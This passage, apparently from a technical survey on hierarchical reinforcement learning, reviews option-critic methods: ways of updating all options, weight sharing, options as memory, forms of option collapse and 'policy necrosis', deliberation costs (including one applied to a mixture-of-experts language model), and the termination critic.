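Klissarov and Precup proposed a simpler way to update all the options. Their method weights each option's update by the probability that the option would be running when the agent arrives in a state, given the option that was running on the previous step. Suppose option A was running and stops with probability 0.25, in which case the high-level policy picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. A's weight is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90, and B's is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The algorithm already has the stopping and selection probabilities, so it needs no additional model.

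Unlike responsibilities, these weights do not depend on the action. A successful action can therefore shift both options' policies towards it, even if B would rarely have taken it. This could make the options more alike. To limit the risk, Klissarov and Precup added a setting for how often the algorithm updates all the options instead of just the one that ran.

In the four-rooms grid, an agent using the method to learn all its options from scratch reached option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes, and its results varied less across 50 runs. The options were more alike when the algorithm always updated all of them, but updating them all only some of the time restored much of the difference. In a second task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, there was no clear relation between how often the algorithm updated all the options and how different they were.

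Maps of the four-rooms options show that under option-critic, the agent picked one option much more often than the others. Where it was unlikely to pick an option, that option's actions did not seem to lead anywhere useful. The new method divided the grid more evenly and gave the options more sensible actions in places where the agent seldom used them. This would help an operator who starts an option by hand in an unusual place, though a sensible action may not be the one the operator expects.

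The gains also appeared with neural networks. On a task with a simulated two-legged walker, the method scored 617 with two options and 535 with eight, while a stronger variant of option-critic scored 326 and 212. In another task, a four-legged robot learned to walk forward before the researchers put walls in its way. One of its options then moved it forward and the other took it around the walls, which is close to what a designer might have asked for. Klissarov and Precup saw such behaviour more often with this method than with the comparison method, but some random seeds and learning rates still produced degenerate options.

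### Shared weights

All of these rules set how strongly a step trains each option, but when options share network weights, updating one also changes the others. Suppose the shared part of a network outputs a number, 1.0. Option A multiplies it by 0.5 to get its score for "left", and option B multiplies it by −0.5. An update for A raises the shared number to 1.2. A's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as intended, but B's falls from −0.5 to −0.6. B is now less likely to go left, although it did not run and the algorithm assigned it no responsibility for the step.

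In *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues account for such effects by replacing option-critic's separate gradients with the gradient of the return with respect to all the weights at once. This gives a single update with a term each for the option policies, the termination functions and the high-level policy. The high-level policy's term contains a new factor, the probability that the running option stops. The high-level policy's choice in a state matters only if the running option ends there, so its training concentrates on states where that is likely.

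They compared this joint gradient with the original in seven Atari games, using eight options and a margin that encouraged options to last longer. After 25 million steps, the joint gradient had higher average scores over ten runs in every game, for example 1,680 against 1,042 in Asterix and 318 against 29 in Jamesbond. In separate experiments with three maze games, they raised the margin in stages. The two methods performed about equally while options were short, but the original became unstable once they were long.

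The joint gradient accounts for how changing one option affects another, but only through the return. If training option A changes option B's behavior in states where B seldom runs, the return barely changes, so the gradient does little to prevent this interference. Giving each option more weights of its own would reduce it. Klissarov and Precup tried a separate second-to-last layer for each option, and their method handled this better than the option-critic variant did.

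### Options as memory

In most of these experiments, the agent's observation contained nearly everything it needed to choose a good action. *SOAP-RL* (Ishida and Henriques, 2024) studies tasks where the observation is not enough. In these tasks, the option that is running can carry information about the past, so the agent can use it as memory.

The main test is a corridor with a fork at the end. The first cell is blue or red, and its colour determines whether the reward is up or down at the fork. The agent earns 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. It sees only the colour of the cell it is in. If it runs one option after a blue start and another after a red start, and keeps running that option until the fork, it will still have the information about the first cell's colour when it has to turn.

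Ishida and Henriques developed two algorithms for this. PPOEM computes responsibilities in hindsight from the complete trajectory. SOAP uses only the history available at each step and passes credit for later success back through earlier option choices. They compared both with DAC, a newer implementation of option-critic, and LSTM, a standard type of network with memory. Each agent with options had four. The scores below are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and the best agent gets 1.

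| Method | 3 cells | 10 cells | 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPOEM | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| DAC | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Option-critic | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.06 |

Ishida and Henriques think that PPOEM fails in long corridors because its training uses information that the agent lacks when it acts. After the episode, the turn at the fork can show which option should have been running at the start, but the agent has to choose that option before it reaches the fork. This is the practical effect of the difference between 0.60 and 0.77 for the first step in the earlier example. But part of SOAP's lead over option-critic may have another cause, since the choice of the next option depends on the current one in SOAP and PPOEM but not in option-critic.

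SOAP performed well in the corridor but had no advantage on ordinary benchmarks over PPO, a standard agent without options. On ten Atari games, SOAP averaged 0.89 on the same kind of scale, and PPO averaged 0.93. On six simulated robot tasks, SOAP averaged 0.93 and PPO 0.97. SOAP was much more stable than the option-critic implementation, which scored 0.22 on the Atari games and 0.60 on the robot tasks, but the agent had little need for options in either set of tasks.

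The corridor is a rare case in which the task reward nearly specifies the options. To earn the full reward, the agent must act differently at the fork after a blue start than after a red one, and Ishida and Henriques describe the learned options as "move up at the end" and "move down at the end". But the reward doesn't constrain what an option does before the fork, because both actions there move the agent one cell to the right.

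### Many divisions fit the same experience

Later work has not settled on one rule. Li, Song and Tao (2023) criticise the standard formulation as unstable and inefficient. They represent options as learned vectors in a model that they prove equivalent to the standard one. Liu and Jing's experiments (2026) and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) still build on option-critic.

Updating several options at once can get more learning from each step, as the four-rooms results show. Responsibilities also keep training consistent with the options' current policies, since most of the credit for an action goes to options that were likely to produce it. But for the same reason, they tend to preserve the existing division. Suppose the robot in the cup task has learned to alternate between options A and B. If only the option in charge of each stage would take the correct action there,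 that option gets all the responsibility, and the update strengthens the alternating pattern. The update would reinforce any of the 16 possible assignments in the same way, including the designer's.

Ishida and Henriques call the unsupervised division of episodes into options ill-defined because "there could be many equally valid solutions", and they suggest first training varied sub-policies on different tasks. Recorded demonstrations present a similar problem when nobody has marked where one skill ends and the next begins.

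Limiting the number of switches rules out some assignments but does not single out the intended one. If the cup robot may switch at most once, 8 of the 16 assignments remain. Two match the designer's plan to switch after the grasp, two use a single option throughout, and four switch one stage too early or too late.

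## How learned options collapse or fail

An agent that learns its options from the task reward can end up with options that stop after every step, one option that runs for the whole episode, or several options that behave almost identically. Researchers call these outcomes option collapse or degeneration. The agent can also perform well even when individual options are wrong in many states, because other options are right in those states.

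A log of which option runs at each step shows some of these failures but not others. In the examples below, an agent with options A, B and C takes twelve steps, and a slash marks each point where an option stops.

| Outcome of training | Possible log |
|---|---|
| Distinct options that last | AAAA/BBBBB/CCC |
| Options that last one step | A/A/C/B/B/A/C/C/A/B/B/C |
| One option for the whole episode | AAAAAAAAAAAA |
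| Near-copies | AAAA/BBBBB/CCC |
| Options that are wrong in many states but cover for each other | AAAA/BBBBB/CCC |

Options that are near-copies of each other can produce exactly the same log as distinct options, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing what the options do in the same states.

### Options that last one step

The termination gradient compares an option only with its alternatives, and noise in that comparison tends to shorten options during training. Lengthening them again does not by itself raise the return. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) considers a state where running one option for k steps is best. Choosing that option twice for k/2 steps each, or four times for k/4 steps each, produces the same movements and therefore the same return.

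*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mobile robot. An option-critic agent with four options controlled the robot, which had to cross a four-room maze from the southwest corner to the northeast corner, moving in one of eight directions at each step. It received a reward at the goal, a large penalty for hitting a wall and a small penalty for any other step.

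They varied the margin that the algorithm adds to every option advantage to discourage options from stopping. Each row below averages five runs, and training ended after about 500,000 steps if the agent was still improving.

| Margin | Average option length | Training steps until the path stopped improving | Steps in the shortest path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
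| 0.04 | 5.8 | 189,630 | 31.2 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.06 | 16.8 | 422,089 | 37.0 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 500,336 | 41.8 |

Without a margin, the options collapsed to barely more than one step, which removed the hierarchy because one-step options are just single actions. On this task, the agent still learned fastest and found a path about as short as any other.

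Johnson and Weitzenfeld also drew the robot's paths with one colour for each option. Even without a margin, some paths had stretches of a single colour because the high-level policy kept picking the same option. An observer could mistake such a stretch for one long run of the option, so a useful trace has to record when options stop as well as which one is running.

In another experiment, Johnson and Weitzenfeld removed the termination function and forced every option to stop after each step. This agent needed 172,864 training steps, compared with 118,490 for one that learned when to stop, and the final paths were about equally long. They report the difference in training steps as highly significant and conclude that learned terminations help. But the standard agent, with a margin of 0.01, averaged 112,610 steps in one of their experiments and 175,056 in another on the same maze, apparently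 with identical settings, which is a larger gap than the one between learned and forced termination.

In a comparison with PPO, which has no options, the option-critic agent needed an average of 175,056 steps and PPO needed 459,397. Long-lasting options are probably not why the option-critic agent learned faster, since the agent with one-step options learned faster still.

### One option for the whole episode

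The last rows of the table show the opposite failure. With a margin of 0.08, an option lasted 45 steps on average and the shortest path took about 50, so a single option covered almost the whole path. The robot's path therefore appears in one colour from start to goal.

A large margin causes this by outweighing real differences between options. Suppose the running option is worth 0.80 and choosing afresh is worth 0.85. The option advantage is −0.05, so training would normally make stopping more likely. Adding a margin of 0.1 raises it to +0.05, so training makes stopping less likely even though a better option is available.

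One option can also take over without a large advantage over the others. Training only the option that ran can be enough, because an option that runs more often improves more and is then chosen more often. Kamat and Precup add that the termination function supports only the best option and suppresses others that would lead to nearly optimal behaviour.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld point out that an agent with one all-purpose option is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Their results fit this, since the agents with the largest margins learned about as slowly as PPO. A log that shows "option 3" from start to finish doesn't help an operator predict what the robot will do next.

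Both failures depend on how often options stop, so a designer might try to fix the stopping points by hand. Johnson and Weitzenfeld did this by ending options only at the doorways and the goal. The agent then took 350,398 training steps instead of 163,815, and its paths were 43.4 steps long instead of 32.4. They attribute the difference to exploration, because the agent could switch options only at the fixed points. They did not measure how good the stopping points themselves were. The agent still learned the option policies from the task reward, so only the stopping points were set by hand.

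### Near-copies

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term option collapse specifically for options that behave almost identically. The shared reward makes this likely, because it pushes every option that runs in a state towards the same best action.

Where options stop can affect whether they collapse onto one policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained terminations on a separate objective and found that options with meaningful end points did not collapse, although they all maximised the same reward.

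When two options are near-copies, a trace shows the agent switching between them without changing its behaviour. For example, the agent might walk straight down a corridor while the log switches from option A to option B and back. This only suggests that A and B are near-copies, since different options can choose the same actions in a corridor and different actions elsewhere. Starting each option in the same set of states and comparing the actions it picks tests this directly.

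### Does option-critic split a problem into smaller ones?

In *Factored State Abstraction for Option Learning*, a master's thesis at MIT, Abdulhai (2021) traces both near-copies and short options to the same cause. Each option in option-critic learns a policy over the entire state space, so according to the thesis, adding options makes the problem larger instead of breaking it into smaller ones.

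In a small maze with 16 states and 4 actions, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Without options, the agent has to choose one action for each state, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible policies. With three options, it has to choose both an option and an action for each state. That gives 12 combinations per state and 12¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, possible policies. If each option instead covered only the states that matter for its own job (8, 3 and 4 of them), the total would be 4⁸ + 4³ + 4⁴ = 65,856.

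The count is correct, but it does not show that learning gets harder. Each list of actions allows 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, ways to divide the states among the three options, all of which produce the same behaviour. The number of optimal solutions therefore grows by the same factor as the number of possibilities, so a random guess is just as likely to be optimal. Gradient methods also don't search through these lists one by one. The figure of 65,856 assumes that the agent already knows which states belong to which job, but working that out is the hard part of option discovery.

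Abdulhai's method, state-abstracted option-critic, is designed to learn this. It breaks the observation into several learned components and gives each option a fixed subset of them. The high-level policy still receives all the components. The scores below are average rewards at the end of training in three grid worlds, over ten runs. A2C is a standard agent without options.

| Task | A2C | Option-critic | State-abstracted option-critic |
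|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Two rooms | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Key and door | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Option-critic did worse than the agent without options in two of the three tasks. Its scores also varied widely. In the key-and-door task, they averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so some runs probably solved the task while others hardly learned anything.

Abdulhai attributes the low scores to options that failed to specialise and stopped too often. Two further results support the claim that they failed to specialise. When all options had to use the same components of the observation, the new method did worse than in most of its other variants. On a robot-arm task described by only four numbers, all of them relevant, it had no clear advantage over option-critic.

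In the key-and-door task, a trace of the new method shows one option for the key, one for the door and one for the walk to the goal, the division a designer would have chosen. The thesis contains no matching trace for option-critic, so it compares the two methods on reward, not on how they divided the task. The narrower claim that nothing in option-critic makes it split a problem is well supported, because every division of the cup task gives the same return.

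### Options that are wrong but covered by others

Bacon and colleagues demonstrated option-critic in the four-rooms grid, where an agent with more options reaches the goal faster. Options allow longer courses of behaviour, but adding them also adds separate policies and gives the high-level policy more choices. Liu and Jing varied these factors separately in a preprint of September 2026. They found that most options are wrong in most states, and concluded that extra options help because they are wrong in different states, not because they allow longer courses of behaviour.

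They trained agents with one, two, four or eight options, 350 times for each setting, and kept the original learning settings. The goal was in the east doorway, and five versions of the grid differed in how often and how far a move could deviate. They tested the original reward of 1 at the goal and a reward of −1 for every step. After training, they froze each agent, switched off random actions within options and exactly calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, counting at most 1,000. The high-level policy still picked a random option 10% of the time.

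#### The test for policy necrosis

The four-rooms grid is small enough to solve exactly, so Liu and Jing could list the optimal actions in each cell. They call an option necrotic in a cell if it has committed to an action outside that list.

When each step gives a reward of −1, the acceptable actions are those that bring the agent closer to the goal along an open path. Two actions are acceptable in 65 of the 103 non-goal cells. The option passes if its preferred action is acceptable. With the original reward, it fails if it gives the acceptable actions a combined probability below 1%.

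The test also distinguishes bad options from bad choices between options. Each cell falls into one of three cases: every option is necrotic, a good option exists but the high-level policy prefers a necrotic one, or the high-level policy prefers a good one. Adding options can reduce the number of cells where every option is necrotic, even if no individual option improves.

#### Why an option locks onto a wrong action

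Each option stores a preference for every action in every cell and converts the preferences into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly a small difference in preference affects the probabilities. The original experiments used a temperature of 0.001, which makes even tiny differences decisive. Together with a learning rate of 0.25, it multiplies every advantage by 0.25/0.001 = 250. (The advantage here is the estimated value of an action minus the value of running the option from that cell.)

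Suppose the four moves start equally likely and the first one the agent tries has an estimated advantage of 0.008. A single update raises its probability from 0.25 to about 0.71. An advantage of 0.032 would raise it to about 0.999.

The option is then unlikely to recover. The agent rarely tries the other three actions, so it gets almost no evidence in their favour. Evidence against the chosen action also has little effect, because updates shrink as the action's probability approaches 1. For example, a later advantage of −0.032 would lower the probability by only about a thousandth of a percentage point in one update. Value estimates are mostly uninformed early in training, so the action the option settles on is close to arbitrary.

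In a trace, an agent running a necrotic option might push against a wall or shuffle between two cells until a failed move or a change of option frees it. If the agent never runs the option in the affected cells, the trace shows nothing unusual.

#### Restoring exploration

To test this explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes in the original way, with no extra random actions inside options. They then made two exact copies of each agent. For the remaining 500 episodes, one copy continued as before and the other took a random action 10% of the time. Neither copy took random actions within options during the final evaluation, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned.

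With a single option, the expected number of steps was 318.7 when the copies separated. The unchanged copy ended training at 306.7. The exploring copy reached 156.1 within ten episodes, 76.6 after a hundred and 55.4 at the end, and it did better than the unchanged copy in all 350 runs. The table gives the final results with the original reward, averaged over the five versions of the grid.

| Options | Steps without restored exploration | Steps with restored exploration | Runs that improved, out of 350 |
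|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 |

One option with exploration performed about as well as eight options without it. Exploration made the eight-option agent slightly worse.

The effect was even larger with a reward of −1 per step. A single option trained without exploration reached the goal within 1,000 steps 3.7% of the time, while one trained with exploration throughout did so 99.9% of the time, in 36.5 steps on average. Adding more options to the exploring agent slowed it down, and with eight options it took 85.0 steps on average. The same amount of experience had to train eight policies instead of one, and the high-level policy had to learn to distinguish between them.

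Liu and Jing repeated the comparison with neural networks in two continuous versions of the four rooms, one where the agent moved directly and one where it controlled its acceleration. With one option and no added exploration, agents took 977 and 970 steps in the two versions, close to the limit of 1,000. Occasional random actions reduced this to 299 and 250, and a bonus for keeping the policy random reduced it to 207 and 156. These experiments cannot confirm necrosis state by state, because the states of a continuous maze cannot all be listed. But a single option still failed in the acceleration version at a temperature of 0.5, five hundred times the original, so the problem is not confined to the most extreme setting.

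#### Redundant coverage

The main evidence for the role of extra options comes from the version of the grid with the most frequent jumps to random cells and a reward of −1 per step. For agents that never explored, an average option was necrotic in 59.0% of cells when it was the only one and in 59.4% when there were eight. Individual options did not improve, but the share of cells where every option was necrotic fell steeply as options were added. The fourth column of the table below is calculated from the second and third.

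| Options | Every option is wrong | A good option exists, but the agent prefers a wrong one | The agent prefers a good option | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

Liu and Jing call this redundant coverage. With eight options, the agent almost always has a good one available but prefers it in only about half of the cells. Even so, its expected number of steps falls by 77%. One likely reason is that the high-level policy still picks an option at random 10% of the time. A random pick can free an agent stuck in a cell where at least one option is good.

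The options also fail in the same cells more often than chance would predict. If their failures were independent, all eight would be wrong in only 1.5% of cells. Liu and Jing calculate that eight options gave as much coverage as 6.2 independent ones in this setting and 4.1 with the original reward. Their rule of thumb that K options are equivalent to about K/2 independent ones fits the 4.1 figure but underestimates the 6.2.

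The result may also mean that the original comparison with an agent that had no options exaggerated the advantage of options. Bacon and colleagues used the same temperature of 0.001 for that agent's policy, so it too could have become stuck on wrong actions, with no second policy to compensate. This is a conjecture, because Liu and Jing did not rerun that comparison.

### Forcing options to stop at every step

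Liu and Jing made every option stop after one action, which should remove the gains from extra options if those gains come from longer courses of behaviour. With a reward of −1 per step, the results hardly changed. With one, two, four and eight options, agents with learned terminations took 962.5, 821.4, 377.2 and 117.4 steps, and agents with forced termination took 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. None of the differences between the two kinds of agent was distinguishable from zero.

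With the original reward, the effect of learned termination depended on the number of options. Over the last 100 training episodes in each of the five grids, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 11.6% to 23.8% with two options, changed it by at most 5% in either direction with four, and increased it by 11.1% to 37.0% with eight. The neural-network versions showed no consistent pattern.

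The abstract's claim that the learned termination rule "contributes nothing" is too strong given the results with two options. The data support the weaker claim that the rule's benefit is unreliable and doesn't explain why agents improve with more options.

#### What the theorems establish

Liu and Jing prove that options stop at every step if the baseline is the maximum and the high-level policy uses the same value estimates. Learned termination is then identical to forced termination.

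Their second theorem covers agents that sometimes pick an option because they have seldom tried it, even though its estimated value is low. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. Each option has two actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both actions of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates that the good option is worth 0 and the bad one 1/2.

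The high-level policy would eventually try the good option again because it has so little evidence about that option. But the termination rule depends only on the estimates, and since 1/2 is more than 0, it keeps the bad option running. The agent never collects the evidence to correct its mistake and loses 1/4 of a point per step forever. With forced termination, the high-level policy can explore, and the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

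Forced termination is safe in this sense because of the third theorem. If options never last more than one step, the agent is equivalent to a non-hierarchical agent that chooses among all option-action pairs, so existing guarantees for non-hierarchical agents apply.

These are worst-case results. The proven bounds in the example separate only after about 44,000 steps. Liu and Jing also give an example with the opposite outcome, in which the agent is already running the best option and learned termination prevents pointless exploration. The proofs also assume an agent that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, whereas the option-critic agents in the experiments picked a random option 10% of the time.

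An older theorem by Sutton and colleagues shows that interrupting an option improves performance whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true values and that its high-level policy stays fixed. During training, the values are estimates and stopping decisions affect which evidence the agent gets, so the results do not contradict the theorem.

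### How far the necrosis results reach

Liu and Jing ran all their experiments on one floor plan. They tested different rewards, several kinds of noise and two continuous versions, but no video games or robots with many joints. Other option-critic agents explore more within their options. The agents that Bacon and colleagues trained on Atari games were penalized for settling on one action too early, and Johnson and Weitzenfeld used a similar penalty and a temperature of 1. Necrosis may be much rarer in such agents, but nobody appears to have measured it in them.

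Measuring it would be difficult because the test requires a list of acceptable actions for every state. For larger environments, Liu and Jing suggest comparing options with a reference policy, or looking for states where an option's policy has become nearly certain and its updates have almost vanished. But the reference policy could be wrong, and a policy can also be nearly certain because the option has learned the right action.

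The test can be too strict as a measure of performance. In the grid with the most frequent random jumps, a single option that had explored during training was still necrotic in at least 35% of cells, even though it reached the goal almost every time. The test counts a step sideways as a failure, just like pushing against a wall, but a sideways step may add only a short detour.

The preprint seems to have received no reply or independent replication as of early October 2026. Klissarov and colleagues describe general solutions to option degeneration as an open area of research. They discuss options that last only one step and single options that take over, but not the possibility that extra options hide each other's faults.

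Necrosis also measures only whether an option suits the task. An option intended to go to the doorway farther from the goal would be necrotic in many cells even if it worked perfectly, because its moves lead away from the goal. Eight identical copies of the optimal policy would not be necrotic in any cell, even though they are all the same skill. Restoring exploration repaired the agent's performance in the four rooms, but the best repaired agent had only one option, so an operator could not have sent it to a different doorway by selecting another.

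## Constraining how long, where and how differently options act

Researchers have added constraints to option-critic that affect only the form of the options, such as how long they last, where they start and stop, and how much they differ. The designer still doesn't have to say what any option is for. These constraints can prevent some kinds of option collapse, but unintended options can still satisfy all of them.

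### A price for switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, developed the margin from the original Atari experiments into a deliberation cost. They start from the idea that an agent has limited computing time. Choosing an option takes effort, while following one takes very little, so an agent that chooses less often can act and learn faster. Each time an option stops, the agent pays a cost η, and training maximises

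Σ α(s, o) [Q(s, o) − η D(s, o)]

Here α(s, o) is the probability of starting in state s with option o, Q(s, o) is the expected return, and D(s, o) is the expected number of stops, with later stops counting for less. The termination gradient then adds the cost to the option advantage:

−Σ μ(s′, o) [∂βₒ(s′)/∂ϑ] (A(s′, o) + η)

Suppose the critic estimates that continuing the current option is worth 0.92 and choosing again is worth 0.95. The option advantage is then −0.03. Adding a cost of 0.05 gives +0.02, so the update makes the option more likely to continue, even though choosing again has the higher estimated value. The option can still stop there, because the update lowers the probability of stopping without setting it to zero.

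Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability 0.9 at every step and γ is 0.99, the average penalty per step is (1 − 0.99 × 0.9)η, or about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that always stops after one step.

In the cup task, where a robot has to reach, grasp, carry and let go, this cost favours the wrong division of these movements between the two options. The table below uses η = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and assumes that either option could learn all four movements.

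| Option in charge of states 1–4 | Switches | Return minus switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 0 | 0.729 |
| A, A, A, B | 1 | 0.693 |
| A, A, B, B (intended) | 1 | 0.689 |
| A, B, B, B | 1 | 0.684 |
| A, B, A, B | 3 | 0.607 |

The switching penalty rules out constant alternation, but the designer's split now scores lower than a single option that does everything. The designer's split also scores slightly lower than one in which B only lets go of the cup, because discounting reduces the penalty for later switches. A second option is worth having only if it improves the return by more than the penalty for switching to it, for instance because one option cannot represent both halves of the job.

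Harb and colleagues also argue that longer options make an agent easier to interpret, because an option's index is a compressed description of what the agent is doing. This argument holds only if each index stands for a distinct behaviour.

### Longer options in Atari games

Harb and colleagues tested the cost in four Atari games. They combined option-critic with A3C, which trains one network on many copies of a game at once, and named the result A2OC. Without a cost, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. Higher costs lowered this probability, but the effect varied by game because a given cost matters less in games where the agent receives more reward.

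They tried two versions of the cost. One counts only the stop the option is about to make. The other also counts all later stops, so the critic has to predict future switching as well as future reward. The table shows final scores for some of the settings.

| Cost | Stops counted | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010 | Current | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
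| 0.020 | Current | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030 | Current | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.020 | All | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | All | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | All | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

A moderate cost that counted only the current stop improved the score in all four games. Otherwise, scores varied erratically with the cost. When the cost counted all stops, raising it from 0.025 to 0.030 cut the Asterix score from 8,700 to 2,450, and at 0.005 the agent scored 0 in Hero. Harb and colleagues report no measure of spread, so some of this variation may be due to chance. Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe the method as highly sensitive to the size of the cost.

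The options' behavior is easiest to see in Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover as much of a grid of paths as possible without running into enemies. Without the cost, the agent switched options constantly along its route. With the cost, it kept one option for long stretches and ended it only at certain intersections, where it could pick an option that led in another direction.

This resembles what a designer might want, and it has a simple explanation. Between intersections, all sensible options do much the same thing, so the advantage of a new choice is smaller than the cost of switching. At an intersection, the difference in value can be large enough to justify a switch. The traces show that options last and that they end at decision points, but not that a given option would turn the same way at every intersection, which an operator would need to know before naming it "turn left".

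### The same cost in a language model

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (April 2026) applies the deliberation cost to a memory problem. A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The selection changes at almost every token, so if the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the computer has to keep loading new ones, which slows it down.

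The experiments used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts each. Normally, a router in each layer picks four experts for every token. The new method adds a controller to each layer that limits the router to a set of 16 experts, or eight in a stricter version. This set is the option. At each token, the controller either keeps the current set or switches to another and incurs the switching penalty. The router still picks four experts for every token, so the active experts can change while the set stays the same.

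The reward is higher when the constrained model gives its chosen token a probability close to or below the original model's. On average, this penalises departures from the original model's behaviour. The table gives accuracy with 16 available experts, and its last column covers all three tests.

| Setting | MATH | MMLU | MMMLU | Tokens at which the set changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 54.5–58.6% |
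| Cost 0.02 | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% | 4.1–4.2% |
| Cost 0.03 | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Cost 0.04 | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% | 1.2% |

MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU. The original model has no controller, so its last figure shows how often the router's choices would have forced a change of set. At the lowest cost, the model kept roughly 90% of its accuracy while changing sets less than a tenth as often. With only eight available experts, accuracy fell much more, to 27.5% on MATH at the same cost.

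Each setting had one training run, and each test used 200 questions. The method also beat several ways of permanently removing experts, the best of which scored 53.5% on MATH. But those models received no further training, so the comparison does not separate the benefits of switching sets and of training. The experiments also did not measure whether the method ran faster or used fewer resources. The penalty for switching was an adjustable setting, not based on measured loading times.

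*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* does not claim that a set of experts corresponds to a topic or skill. Its plots show which experts were available at each token, and its closing discussion only suggests that future work might exploit a link with lasting features of text, such as topics and arguments. A person would struggle to name the options, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 experts from 32 and each layer switches independently. This doesn't matter for saving memory, which requires options that last, and the deliberation cost provides them.

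### Does the pressure to stop remain?

One objection to deliberation costs is that they offset the pressure towards one-step options without removing it. Noise in the value estimates still affects the termination update. A cost of 0.05 is enough to offset the error if the critic undervalues the running option by 0.03, but not if it does so by 0.10. The effect of a given cost also depends on the size of the returns, so a cost that is large enough early in training could become too small as the agent improves.

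Liu and Jing's proof that options trained on return stop at every step does not directly apply to options trained with a deliberation cost, because the cost changes the objective. The proof depends on continuing never being worth more than choosing again. With a penalty of η for stopping, keeping the best option is worth η more than stopping and picking it again.

The reply is correct about the theorem, because one-step options are no longer optimal when every stop is penalized. It does not show that noisy training will find options of a useful length. A2OC's options in the four-rooms grid tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere, which suggests that it often doesn't. The objection is also stronger against the version that penalizes only the current stop. In that version, the critic's values still come from the task reward alone, and the penalty is a constant that offsets their effect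 on termination.

### Predictable end points

The comparison between options disappears entirely if the termination functions have an objective of their own. In the termination critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the task reward still trains the option policies, but termination depends on how predictable an option's final state is. The algorithm minimises the entropy of the final states,

H = −Σ P(x | o) log P(x | o)

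where P(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x, averaged over all the places where the agent starts it. An option that always ends in the east doorway has an entropy of zero. If it ends there half the time and in the south doorway the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. With a 90:10 split, it is about 0.47 bits. Averaging over starting places matters because otherwise an option could have a different, perfectly predictable end point for each start.

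The algorithm learns a model that predicts where each option will end from any given state. After an option has run, the algorithm compares each state along the way with the state where the option stopped. Suppose the option ends in the doorway 60% of the time and in a certain mid-room cell 5% of the time. If it goes through the doorway and stops in the cell, the main term of the update for the doorway is log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5, so the option becomes more likely to stop in the doorway next time. If it instead crosses the cell and stops in the doorway, the term for the cell is about −2.5, and the option becomes less likely to stop in the cell. A second term corrects for the starting state and is zero if that state does not affect these probabilities.

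The entropy is lowest when an option always ends in the same state, whichever state that is. In a test with three states, the algorithm concentrated termination on the state the agent visited most, as long as the initial probability of stopping there was not too low. In a house, the most visited state could be a doorway, but it could also be the robot's charging station.

In the four-rooms grid, the termination critic produced small regions where options were likely to stop, though not always a single region per option. These options had distinct end points and characteristic behaviour, a clear improvement on options that stop everywhere or never. The agent also learned faster than A2OC on average across the settings tested.

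Harutyunyan and colleagues then tested whether predictable end points help planning. They built sets of four options that headed for doorways, room centres or randomly chosen cells, and varied how precisely the options stopped at their targets. They combined each set with the single actions, ran ten sweeps of value iteration and averaged the results over every possible goal. Sets with more predictable end points generally allowed faster planning. The options learned by the termination critic did about as well as the better sets with random targets.

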